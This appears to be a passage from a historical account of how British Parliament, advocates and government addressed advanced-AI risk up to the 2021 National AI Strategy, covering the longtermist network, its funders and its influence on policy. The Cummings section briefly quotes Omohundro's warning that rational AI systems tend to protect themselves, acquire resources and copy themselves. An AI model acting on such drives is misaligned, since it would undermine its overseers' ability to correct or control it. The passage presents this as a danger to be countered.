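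On the other side, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, said that its members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" and believed that the risks of AI could be avoided or reduced. Lord Giddens thought there were "good logical reasons" why machines would never match or surpass human intelligence in general, but did not give them. Lord Suri blamed films such as *The Terminator* for the public's mistrust and hoped the report would improve AI's image. Viscount Hanworth considered the main hazards "familiar and mundane" and proposed to address them with better mathematical education.

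CSER influenced the debate more than these speeches suggest, but mostly on other questions. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary who had visited the centre the week before, quoted Avin at length in favour of British leadership in negotiations on autonomous weapons. Rees and Erroll both recommended a report on the malicious use of AI that researchers from CSER and elsewhere had published in February. Rees summarised its near-term concerns, which were cyberattacks, drones and targeted misinformation.

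Lord Henley, replying for the government, agreed with Rees that it would be rash to predict the next 20 years and said that Britain should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities". He organised his speech around four themes from the Hall and Pesenti review: data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. On ethics, he mentioned Reid and the Bishop of Oxford but reduced their concerns to legal liability, which he referred to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He also warned against regulating too early, recalling the law that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car.

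Henley did not mention AGI or loss of control. He had little time and many questions to answer, none of them about those subjects. The four peers who raised the long-term danger had described it without asking what the government was doing about it. The motion was only to "take note" of the report, so agreeing to it did not commit anyone to anything.

### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, was the most prominent British politician to mention the danger in these years. In a speech about technology to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019, he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink-eyed terminators" sent from the future to cull the human race. The remark was a joke, and he did not return to the idea.

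Johnson's serious warning was about surveillance and censorship by authoritarian states. He wanted countries to agree on common principles for emerging technologies, so that designers would build in freedom and openness from the start, and he invited other leaders to a summit in London in 2020. The Lords AI committee had proposed a similar summit, but on AI alone. Johnson's summit did not take place that year, the first of the pandemic.

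In his speech, Johnson committed the government to hosting a meeting and arguing for shared principles. He promised no research on controlling advanced AI, no money for it, no new law and no official in charge of it. Even so, he had made the rules for new technology a subject for heads of government, and an official who wanted to put AI safety on an international agenda could have cited the speech.

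### Later speeches and their effect

The House of Commons showed less interest than the Lords. When MPs debated AI on 29 June 2023, Matt Warman, who had served on the science committee during its 2016 inquiry, said it was extraordinary that they had never held a general debate on the subject before (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Two MPs raised related concerns in other debates. In May 2021 Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat, called for a law to protect future generations and listed "risks from future technologies" beside climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics. She did not mention AI by name. The *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) acknowledged that the group's staff had drafted some of her words. In December 2022 the Conservative MP Luke Evans gave what he called the first Commons speech written by an AI, and used it to raise concerns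 about regulation at a time of rapid advances.

By then the APPG was much larger than the student project of 2017. It had employed staff since March 2019, and its membership grew from 23 then to 108 in June 2021, about 7.5% of all MPs and peers. Two grant-makers, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, covered its costs of £63,500 for the 13 months to June 2021. But membership required little, and the staff considered only seven of the MPs highly engaged.

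The group also moved away from AI as a subject in its own right. Its main campaign was for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which would have made public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, introduced the bill in the Lords. The staff's other main interest was how the government identifies and manages risks of every kind. This was a sensible choice for a small organisation, because a proposal for better planning could attract members who would never have supported a warning about superintelligence. Brian and Hilton likewise advised others to pursue ideas that were likely to find support.

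The group had helped to secure a Lords inquiry into extreme risks. It also claimed some credit for the Scottish National Party's promise to legislate for the long-term effects of public decisions, and for the British government's commitment in March 2021 to review how it assesses national risks. Brian and Hilton attributed 85% of the government's commitment to the group, but thought there was "a decent chance" that it would have happened anyway. These are the staff's own estimates, in a document written partly for their funders. A thank-you letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser gives some support to the claim about risk assessment. None of the policy changes they claimed was specifically about AI.

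Very few members raised the danger itself. On the floor of the two Houses, Rees, Reid, Erroll and the Bishop of Oxford discussed it directly, the bishop partly to explain why he had stopped worrying about it. Hobhouse and Evans touched on it only indirectly. In the Commons committee, Stringer, Jim Dowd and Tania Mathias had asked witnesses about control or alignment. Others surely mentioned the idea in passing, but even twice as many members as those named here would be a tiny share of a Parliament with more than 1,400.

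There is no sign that any of their speeches changed government policy on advanced AI. Neville-Rolfe and Henley made no promise on the subject in their replies that anyone could later have held them to. Rees had more effect through CSER and the APPG, which he helped to build, than through his speeches in the chamber.

Peers became much more direct once the subject was prominent. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had also spoken in the 2016 jobs debate, warned the Lords of extinction from superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence (Hansard, 2026).

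## Longtermist advocacy to government, 2019 to 2022

Speeches in Parliament had done little to change policy on advanced AI. From 2019, a small network of researchers and former civil servants increasingly raised the subject directly with government departments. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many were also longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry especially about human extinction because it would also prevent all future lives, so they think even a small reduction in the risk is worth a lot of effort.

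### The network and its funders

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank first called Alpenglow, worked most closely with officials. Its founders had both worked in government. Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches in the Secretary of State's office. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, according to her profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CLTR gave officials expert advice, looked for weaknesses in their policies, held workshops and helped to place specialists in government, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

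CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI supplied much of the research. The Centre began as part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. People often had roles at several of these organisations. Mercer and Dannreuther were research affiliates at CSER. Jess Whittlestone moved from CSER to CLTR, where she became head of AI policy. Jade Leung sat on CLTR's board while she worked for the AI company OpenAI. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was seconded to the Cabinet Office.

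They also shared funders. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR more than $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum. The fund also helped pay the staff of the APPG for Future Generations, and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded CSER. CLTR received over £1 million from a private foundation and $100,000 from a fund for effective altruist projects, and the Future of Life Institute recommended another $769,000. Together these grants were comparable to one year's budget for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

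Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had far more money. By December 2021 it had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, and $196 million worldwide for work on potential risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records its grant to CLTR of £4 million over three years, which came after this period.

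### The AI proposals in *Future Proof*

CLTR published its main set of proposals, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), on 2 June 2021. The lead author was Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who had co-written the 2014 warning to the government. *Future Proof* argued that Covid-19 had created a brief opportunity to prepare for worse disasters. It concentrated on AI and biological threats because climate change and nuclear weapons already received more attention. It asked for action within 12 months and aimed its proposals at the government's forthcoming AI strategy and Spending Review.

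Most of their case on AI concerned existing technology. People could misuse it, for example by faking videos for political ends. Systems that ran vehicles or power supplies could behave in unintended ways. Widespread use could concentrate power in a few companies and states. They discussed AGI in only one paragraph, citing a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of general human-level AI was 2040. They called such an AI an extreme risk if its goals did not match human values.

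Eight of the proposals were about AI.

| Proposal | Annual cost | Government action by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research from within government | £600,000 | Promised closer monitoring in the 2021 AI strategy |
| Bring AI specialists into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million | Promised to evaluate its technical expertise |
| Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same | Not given | Promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control |
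| Stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 | Promised new testing methods in defence |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given | Had already accepted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, but still did not define the weapons |
| Provide free computing power for AI safety and socially useful research | £35 million | Promised more computing capacity for academics |
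| Fund more research on AI safety | Not given | Promised to support it within a broader research programme |
| Create a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million | Kept the existing safety regimes |

The computing proposal would have cost £35 million a year, out of £42.3 million for all five costed proposals. Many recent advances in AI had required more computing power than universities could afford, and Ord and his co-authors thought this had skewed research towards short-term aims. With free or subsidised computing power, academics could do safety research on large systems and examine the models that companies sold. The United States was already looking into a similar scheme, so British officials could have got the idea from a source other than *Future Proof*.

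The request for research funding was the one most directly concerned with controlling advanced AI. It covered four problems:

- **Alignment.** How can developers train a very capable system to pursue the goals they intended?
- **Robustness.** How can they make it behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, or when someone is trying to mislead it?
- **Interpretability.** How can people inspect a system's internal workings and understand why it might fail?
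- **Assurance.** How can anyone be highly confident that a deep learning system is safe, when traditional methods of checking software usually do not work on it?

This was a much fuller account of the technical problem than the MPs had published in 2016 or the peers in 2018. But it gave no figure for how much the research should cost, so ministers could agree with it without setting aside any money.

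The scheme to recruit specialists was modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists with members of Congress. A British version would also have placed them in the civil service. *Future Proof* suggested permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and scholarships for officials to study AI, like those the Treasury already offered in economics. The promise to evaluate the government's expertise did not solve the shortage of specialists, as Ian Hogarth found in 2023.

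The nuclear proposal addressed the narrower danger of an accidental launch. Ord and colleagues argued that automation in command and communications would make one more likely without proportionate benefits. They also wanted Britain to renounce cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of other states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2022 the government promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. That promise would still allow AI in systems that warn of an attack, and a false warning could start an accidental war.

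The paper proposed testing each system during development and then at intervals until it was retired. Friendly hackers would try to break into the system, and staff would have an incentive to report problems instead of playing them down. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence accepted the need for better testing but did not adopt the whole proposal.

On autonomous weapons, *Future Proof* called the ministry's definition "so high as to be almost meaningless", repeating a complaint Noel Sharkey had made to peers. But the government had told Parliament of its switch to NATO's definition four months before *Future Proof* came out, so the report cannot have prompted that change, and part of its complaint was out of date.

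Another proposal covered all extreme risks, including AI. A Chief Risk Officer would assign each risk to a minister and check that minister's plans. Small units in departments would do the daily work, and an independent institute would look for what they had missed. The structure would cost £8.3 million a year. It would have made someone responsible for advanced AI risk, which none of the new AI bodies had done. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, were still arguing for better preparation the following February.

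### Evidence and consultation responses

Members of the network also answered official calls for evidence. This seldom changes a minister's mind about a controversial subject, but it puts ideas on the record and can make an organisation look like a reliable source. An official who is already interested then finds it easier to justify a meeting.

The responses were often cautious about AGI. In 2021 a special Lords committee on government risk planning asked for evidence, and CSER responded with *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. In it, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained that a hazard becomes a global catastrophe when it damages a system people need to survive, it spreads across the world, and attempts to stop it fail. They warned that competition could lead people to deploy unsafe technology. On AI, they recommended audits and academic research to hold developers to account, and said Britain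 should lead on arms control for military systems. They did not discuss AGI in their main text.

CSER was more direct in September 2021, when it replied to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on a National Resilience Strategy. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) listed "unaligned artificial general intelligence" among several existential risks. They objected to the government's statement that it might not be practicable to plan for statistically unlikely existential risks.

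They argued that a risk that is small each year can be large over a lifetime. If the chance of a disaster is *p* in any year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One high estimate put the annual chance of nuclear war at 1.17%. At that rate, a child born in 2021 would have a nearly 60% chance of experiencing one in their lifetime. They added that space agencies prepare for a large asteroid strike even though the chance of one this century is perhaps one in a million.

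This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a risk simply because it is unlikely to happen soon. It is harder to apply to AGI, because there are no past near misses from which to estimate *p*, and the risk would change with the technology. But the asteroid example shows that a risk does not have to be likely for a government to pay for monitoring it.

According to Maas and colleagues, the government's consultation document gave CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute an "important role" in monitoring existential risks and reporting any change in their likelihood. The researchers asked what kind of reports the government wanted and how it would react to a sudden warning. These questions were fair because a university centre cannot order a department to act on its warnings.

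They also proposed that the government itself do more to monitor AI. Officials could track how quickly it was improving through scientific publications and standard test results, and study deployed systems for signs of harm. At the time, governments mostly learned about AI by calling experts together, which was slow and informal. Maas and his co-authors wanted developers to support their safety claims with outside audits, shared accident reports and reliable measurements of the computing power they used. They also asked for clear lines of responsibility for buying AI systems in defence, a subject on which CSER researchers had been making recommendations since 2020.

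The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published a reply to the government's Resilience Framework two days after the framework came out in December 2022. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, a summary of evidence to the Commons science committee, argued that Britain might need more regulation that applied across sectors and anticipated problems. The peers of 2018 and the CDEI had preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulator.

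### Dominic Cummings

Dominic Cummings reached government by a separate route. He directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, and became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019. He had already written about AI safety on his blog. The full title of one post, *On the referendum #31*, includes the phrase "nuclear/AGI safety". The post opens with several quotations, including one from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who warned that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves, and that these drives lead to dangerous behaviour unless someone counters them. Stuart Russell's pi-calculating machine illustrates the same problem.

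Cummings's main interest in the post was how governments buy and manage technology. He thought poor management held them back more than the technology did. What is known of his time in office fits this concern better than it fits a campaign on AGI. In January 2020 he used his blog to recruit data scientists, along with "weirdos and misfits", for Downing Street. He also pressed for a British agency to fund high-risk research, and in 2021, after he had left, the government announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Future Proof* suggested the agency as a possible funder of AI safety research, but the government did not create it for that purpose.

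Cummings had written about AGI safety, as few people so close to a British Prime Minister ever had, but there is no good public evidence that he changed policy on it in 2019 or 2020. Johnson made his joke about terminators at the United Nations two months after appointing him, but his serious argument there was about surveillance and censorship. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) wrote about Cummings in the month he left, and discussed how a state that used data much more could serve either the left or the right.

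Cummings may have raised AI safety privately, and his interest may have made it more respectable among officials, but neither would necessarily have left a public record. He has since given long interviews about government, such as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dominic Cummings*, whose topics included cyber, nuclear and biological risks. Such interviews can show what he cared about, but his recollections alone would not prove that officials acted on it. He had also left government ten months before it published its AI strategy.

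### How much influence the advocates had

There is good evidence that advocates met and advised officials. In June 2022, a week after the Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy, researchers from CLTR, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. In it, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and worked with the ministry on ways to reduce the risks of military AI. The ministry could easily have contradicted this if it were false. The government also wanted CSER to monitor existential risks, which shows that officials knew of the centre and took it seriously.

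It is harder to show that the advice changed anything. Whittlestone and her co-authors listed several of the ministry's commitments that they said reflected their recommendations, including one to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. Military planners rarely use the term "existential risk" in this sense, so it probably came from these advisers or from people who had read their work. Other commitments, such as better testing and responsible use, are much weaker evidence of influence because many other people were recommending them too.

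The government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, 16 weeks after *Future Proof*. The strategy said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which ministers had not mentioned in their replies to peers. It also made promises on monitoring, expertise, computing power and safety research, all of which *Future Proof* had requested. So many matches in so short a time make some influence likely, but they do not show who wrote the passage on long-term risk, or whether an official who already held these views had put it in. The government had also been preparing the strategy before *Future Proof* appeared.

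On the same day, Johnson quoted Ord by name at the United Nations as saying that humanity was "just old enough" to get into serious trouble. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, was speaking about climate change and mentioned AI only as a way to produce more food. Maas and colleagues found the quotation heartening. It shows that Ord's ideas had reached Downing Street, but not that anyone there shared his fears about AI.

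Publicity is even weaker evidence. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended *Future Proof* to leaders around the world. The week after *Future Proof* was published, Matt Clifford, an investor who later helped to organise the Bletchley summit, interviewed three of the report's contributors for a podcast episode of the same name. They talked mainly about biological threats.

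Some of the boldest claims of influence came later, from people who were raising money. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a recommendation to donors from 2023, credited CLTR with a "proven track record" of influencing British policy. It said CLTR had contributed to the defence AI strategy, a new biosecurity strategy and the extension of the government's secret risk assessment from two years ahead to five. These claims may well be true, especially as they say only that CLTR contributed. But Founders Pledge probably relied partly on CLTR's own account, so its recommendation is not independent confirmation. Advocates who need grants have reasons to claim credit, although they may also keep quiet about some successes so that officials will go on trusting them.

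Whittlestone and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to reconsider whether its existing safety rules were adequate for AI, to recruit experts in AI safety and to set up an advisory panel on extreme risks. They also worried that, in its desire to adopt AI "at pace", the ministry could deploy systems before anyone knew how to check them. The advocates had helped to get a phrase into a defence strategy, but had not yet secured the staff or procedures needed to put it into practice. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the safety commitments in the National AI Strategy and asked the government to fund them in the next Spending Review.

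### The dispute over longtermist influence

Critics argue that a small, well-funded network promoted speculative dangers over harms AI was already causing. Toby Walsh and John Naughton had made a similar complaint to peers in 2017. As the network grew, critics could also object to its power. A few donors, several of whom had made their fortunes in technology, paid for academics, a think tank and the staff of a parliamentary group. Most of the researchers worked at Oxford or Cambridge, and voters had no say in which risks they studied.

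A minister could have mistaken some of the endorsements printed in *Future Proof* for support from unconnected people. Martin Rees was a co-founder of CSER, Lord Browne was a visiting researcher there, and Wera Hobhouse had used words in Parliament that the APPG's staff had drafted. Some of the others who praised it were less close to the network, including Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative cabinet minister, and Baroness Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's national security committee.

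The ethical disagreement is more fundamental. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, an estimate that depends heavily on his own judgement. If future generations count for as much as longtermists believe, preventing even a much less likely catastrophe could matter more than preventing almost any harm to people alive today. Someone turned down for a job because of a biased recruitment tool might reasonably object to a policy based on that calculation.

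The advocates replied that their proposals did not depend on it. Most of *Future Proof*'s recommendations on AI would also help with existing systems, since better testing and more expertise are useful whether or not AGI arrives. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said that it drew on only some of effective altruism's ideas and was also inspired by concern for the victims of disasters such as Covid-19. Avin and colleagues argued that global injustice makes catastrophes more likely and that rising inequality could ruin attempts to prevent them. CSER told the government that the public might rank risks differently from officials, and recommended citizens' assemblies to find out.

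The charge that concern about advanced AI distracted government from present harms is weak for these years. The CDEI worked mostly on present harms, and government had no comparable team for advanced AI risk. Even the £35 million computing fund would have cost little compared with the Sector Deal, which was worth almost £1 billion, and researchers in medicine and clean energy could also have used it.

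The objection about power is more serious, because officials with little technical knowledge could not easily judge what the advocates told them about AGI, and many of the specialists they might have asked for a second opinion had the same funders as the advocates. Technology companies could also advise them, but they had products to sell. *Future Proof* drew on both groups, since one of the three contributors to its AI chapter worked at OpenAI.

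## The National AI Strategy of September 2021

In January 2021 the AI Council, the government's panel of outside experts, published its *AI Roadmap*, which made 16 recommendations and called for a national strategy to set priorities among them. The *Roadmap* does not mention AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, although Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis were among its outside contributors. The government's strategy, published that September, discusses AGI in two passages.

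### From the Roadmap to the strategy

The Council's main messages were that Britain should "double down" on its recent investment in AI, and that it should "look to the horizon" and be ready for disruption. Members wanted the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years, which covers most experts' predicted dates for human-level AI. But when the Council described the next generation of AI, it wrote about systems that learn from small data sets and technologies that connect to the nervous system.

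The Council came closest to addressing the problem of control in one of its proposed research "moonshots", ambitious programmes with a high risk of failure. This one would have developed methods for safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI. Such methods could help with misalignment, because it is hard to know what goal a system is pursuing without seeing how it reaches its decisions. The Council wanted these methods mainly to speed up the use of AI. One of its members, Nick Jennings, had told MPs in 2016 that general AI was an extremely long way away.

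The Office for AI led the work on the strategy. In March 2021 its head told the AI Council that it was important to keep gathering good evidence from across the field (AI Council minutes, 2021). More than 400 people answered a survey that the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The all-party group on AI held three meetings about the strategy between June and September (APPG AI, *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regulation*, 2023).

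On 9 September officials presented the strategy to the AI Council, including its lists of actions for the short, medium and long term. The Council discussed the timing, the coming Spending Review, the overall narrative and the benefits to different regions (AI Council, 2021). AGI does not appear in the minutes, though the safety actions may have been on the lists without anyone commenting on them.

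The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) came out on 22 September as a command paper, so its promises probably had the agreement of ministers outside the two departments that ran the Office for AI. It is a ten-year plan with three pillars:

1. Invest in the long-term needs of the AI industry and researchers, meaning people, data, computing power and finance.
2. Make sure that AI benefits every sector and region.
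3. Govern AI effectively, with rules that encourage innovation and protect the public.

In their foreword, Kwasi Kwarteng, the Business Secretary, and Nadine Dorries, the Digital Secretary, promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" and did not mention AGI.

### What the government wrote about AGI

The first passage comes in the introduction, under the heading "The longer term". It begins by warning that, since the 1950s, periods of hype have given way to "AI winters" and the promised breakthroughs have always remained "about 20 years away". In 2018, peers had used this history to justify setting AGI aside. But the government concluded that, although AGI might "seem like a science fiction concept", concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

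The government then said that its "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of systems "that exist today". This order of priority leaves room for a second focus, but does not indicate how much attention that would get.

In the next sentence, the government took a "firm stance" on three things. The first was to watch how the technology evolves. Officials can do this, and outsiders can check whether they have. The second was to take seriously the possibility of AGI and "more general AI". "More general AI" seems to cover systems that can do many kinds of task, even if they don't match people at every one, so officials would not have to wait for AGI, or agree on its definition, before paying attention.

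The third was to "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". A human-aligned system pursues the goals people intend. This was by far the most ambitious of the three, because private companies were building the most capable systems, and a government needs legal powers or a lot of money to direct them.

The passage ends less clearly. The government expected AI to disrupt society "long before any system 'wakes up'", a phrase that recalls the self-aware machines of the *Terminator* films more than misalignment. But the government also accepted responsibility for examining the "extreme risks" that AGI could bring, along with present threats from "dual-use" technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

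In the second passage, near the end of the third pillar, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" it would mean for Britain and the world.

"Non-aligned" is the most informative word in the sentence because it identifies the machine's goals as the source of danger, rather than consciousness, malice or misuse by criminals. "Unforeseeable changes" is much vaguer, since the changes could be disastrous or very good. "Long term" probably means that the danger is far off, which also makes it easier to put off dealing with it.

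The government next turned to dangers that "must be considered here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. It wanted to protect Britain from "bad actors" who use AI and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The strategy separated misuse from unintended harm caused by a system failure, a distinction that policy papers on AI often blurred.

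### The promised actions

The strategy has a summary table of actions at the front and a numbered list at the end of each pillar. The table and the lists differ slightly on long-term safety.

| Action | Deadline | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | None | Office for AI |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | Horizon-scanning functions within six months | Not named |
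| Work with defence, national security and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | "Next 12 months and beyond" | Not named |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against risks from "potentially concerning actors" | "Next 12 months and beyond" | Not named |
| Support safety through the emphasis on AI theory in a new research programme | Programme to start in the "next 12 months and beyond" | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) |
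| Consider narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue" | None | "Central government", with the security services |

The Office for AI was to coordinate "cross-government processes to accurately assess" the risks. The government said this would include evaluating technical expertise in government and "the value of research infrastructure". It did not promise to hire specialists if departments had too few. This action is in the numbered list but not in the summary table.

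The table is more specific than the main text about monitoring. In the main text, the government called it "critical" to follow AI's progress in a "more precise and timely" way, but set no date. The table lists new horizon-scanning functions to increase the government's "awareness of AI safety", due within six months, by late March 2022. This was the only action on long-term safety with a fixed deadline, but it is missing from the numbered list.

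The action on catastrophic risks is worded differently in the table and the list. In the table, the aim is to understand what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the list, it is to understand how to "anticipate and prevent" them. The second version is more ambitious and drops the aim of advancing AI. In both, the government committed only to understanding the problem.

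The National Security and Investment Act was the only one of these actions that gave ministers real legal power. From 4 January 2022, they could screen investments in sensitive industries and block those that threatened national security. The Act controls who can buy an AI company, but not what the owner then builds. Ministers could use it to keep a powerful system away from a hostile state, but not to stop a company whose ownership raised no security concerns from building a misaligned system.

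None of the research programme's five aims mentioned alignment or AGI. Under the first, UKRI would fund research on the mathematics behind AI and on making AI "responsible and trustworthy". Either kind of research could make advanced systems safer, but universities could have used all the funding without studying how to control such systems.

The government also failed to connect AGI with its plans for regulation. Its main promise under the third pillar was to publish a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022. This would test whether each sector's regulator should go on dealing with AI in its own field, as the peers had recommended in 2018. One reason for keeping that system was that the details always have to be settled "at the level of individual harms and use cases", but AGI has no particular use case. The government recognised a weakness in the system, that some issues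 might "fall between the gaps" between regulators, but it did not say that the White Paper would cover AGI.

### How much the passages committed the government to

The two passages come to about 600 words, around 3% of the document. Two of the 29 numbered actions deal with long-term or catastrophic risk. This is a small share, though larger than general AI received in the MPs' 2016 report.

The strategy names both AGI and misalignment, so it does better than ministers' earlier replies to peers on the first of the four questions, which is whether a document names the risk.

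The National AI Strategy did not assess the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gave no likelihood, timescale or scale of harm. It came closest to an argument in contrasting the field's record of broken promises, which suggests that AGI is far away, with the concern among AI researchers, which suggests that it still deserves attention. The government left the Office for AI to organise an assessment later.

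The strategy made the Office partly responsible for catastrophic risks by giving it a new duty to coordinate an assessment of them. This is much less than being accountable for the risks themselves, and the strategy gave that responsibility to no named minister or official. The Office was also in charge of delivering the whole strategy, so it had to divide its time between long-term safety, skills, data, exports and the use of AI outside London.

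The government set aside no money for any of this. It listed more than £2.3 billion of spending on AI since 2014, including £250 million for AI in the health service and the same amount for self-driving vehicles. None of the items was for research on controlling advanced AI.

Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) argued in *Innovation and opportunity*, an academic journal review, that the whole strategy was best read as a "signalling" document. This description suits the AGI passages well. Signalling takes little effort, but it can still be useful. An official who wanted to work on AI safety could now point to a published policy, and an MP could ask the minister what had come of it.

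### Who wanted the passages

The public record does not show who wrote the passages on AGI or who asked for them. The idea did not come from the Roadmap. It probably did not come from Chris Philp, the technology minister who launched the strategy, since he had been in the job for only a week.

One note to the first passage links to "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a November 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Russell and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. Another note links to a page on AI from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These references suggest that whoever chose them knew the debate about AI safety and wanted to show that serious people were involved in it.

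The government varied its terms for alignment, writing of "non-human-aligned" systems in one sentence, a "human-aligned direction" two sentences later and "non-aligned" AGI towards the end. Read literally, "non-human-aligned" could mean aligned with something other than humans. The varying terms and the two versions of the action on catastrophic risks suggest that several people drafted the text, or that one person did and others edited it in a hurry.

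A member of Downing Street's data science team also observed the Council's meeting on 9 September. Toby Ord had by then advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, according to his biography in *Future Proof*, which he co-wrote. The case that longtermist advocates had some influence rests mainly on the overlap with *Future Proof*, and these contacts add a little to it.

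### Reception

People who worked on AI safety noticed the passages at once. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh said the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks of AI. They were "delighted" by the promise to work with leading researchers on catastrophic risks, and offered the help of their institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. On the EA Forum, a reader quoted the main sentences on AGI under a post titled *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*.

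The government did not draw attention to the catastrophic risks of AGI. In *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit* (2021), Philp said ministers wanted a "permissive mindset" that would make innovation easy while avoiding public harm "where there is evidence it exists". He did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. Requiring evidence of harm also suits these risks badly, because conclusive evidence that a misaligned AGI is harmful would come only after it had done harm.

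The UK Government's press release for the launch, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, quotes 14 supporters besides Philp. They include Hassabis and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, as well as executives from BT, GSK and Rolls-Royce. None mentions AGI or long-term risk. Hassabis, whose company was trying to build general AI, talked about scientific discovery and said he was excited to see how the strategy "translates into action".

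Lawyers and trade publications mostly introduced the strategy as a plan for growth. Kojouri (2021), in *UK Government publishes National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, told clients of the law firm Mayer Brown that the aim was to make Britain an AI powerhouse with progressive, pro-innovation regulation. CMS's *National AI Strategy* began with investment, innovation and governance. Allen & Overy's *The UK's National AI Strategy* began with the Roadmap and the government's other plans for data and technology. *U.K. details plans for national AI strategy*, a single paragraph from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quoted the ministers on growth and did not mention AGI.

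This was a reasonable choice for their readers, because companies needed to know about the coming changes to data protection, copyright and regulation, and the AGI passages placed no duty on anyone outside government. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which had less reason to write for business, did mention the promised assessment of long-term safety in its summary.

Later accounts have also treated the passages as a minor part of the strategy. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government's regulatory focus was still mainly on bias, transparency and jobs, with catastrophic dangers left to a section at the end. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so they had no reason to play down an early success for their own field.

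### Other countries' strategies

The US government had already written about AGI in October 2016, when Barack Obama's White House published a report on the future of AI. The report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the best preparation was to deal with the less extreme risks that already existed, and to fund research on what AI might do in the longer term and how to manage the problems. The British government took a similar approach, dealing with existing systems first and working on the long-term danger separately, but it said outright that it took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously.

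By 2021 the American debate had shifted to rivalry with China. A congressional commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that year that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the commission wanted cautious regulation, more flexible rules and export controls on technology with military uses. The commission advised the government, so its report is not exactly equivalent to a strategy signed by ministers.

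The European Union was more willing than Britain to regulate AI, but chiefly for reasons other than the risks of advanced AI. Its 2018 strategy combined economic growth with data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The European Commission followed it with plans for "excellence and trust" in 2020 and a proposed AI law in April 2021. Unlike anything in the British strategy, the law would have bound companies. The European plans did more to control systems already on sale but were less explicit about AGI than the British strategy.

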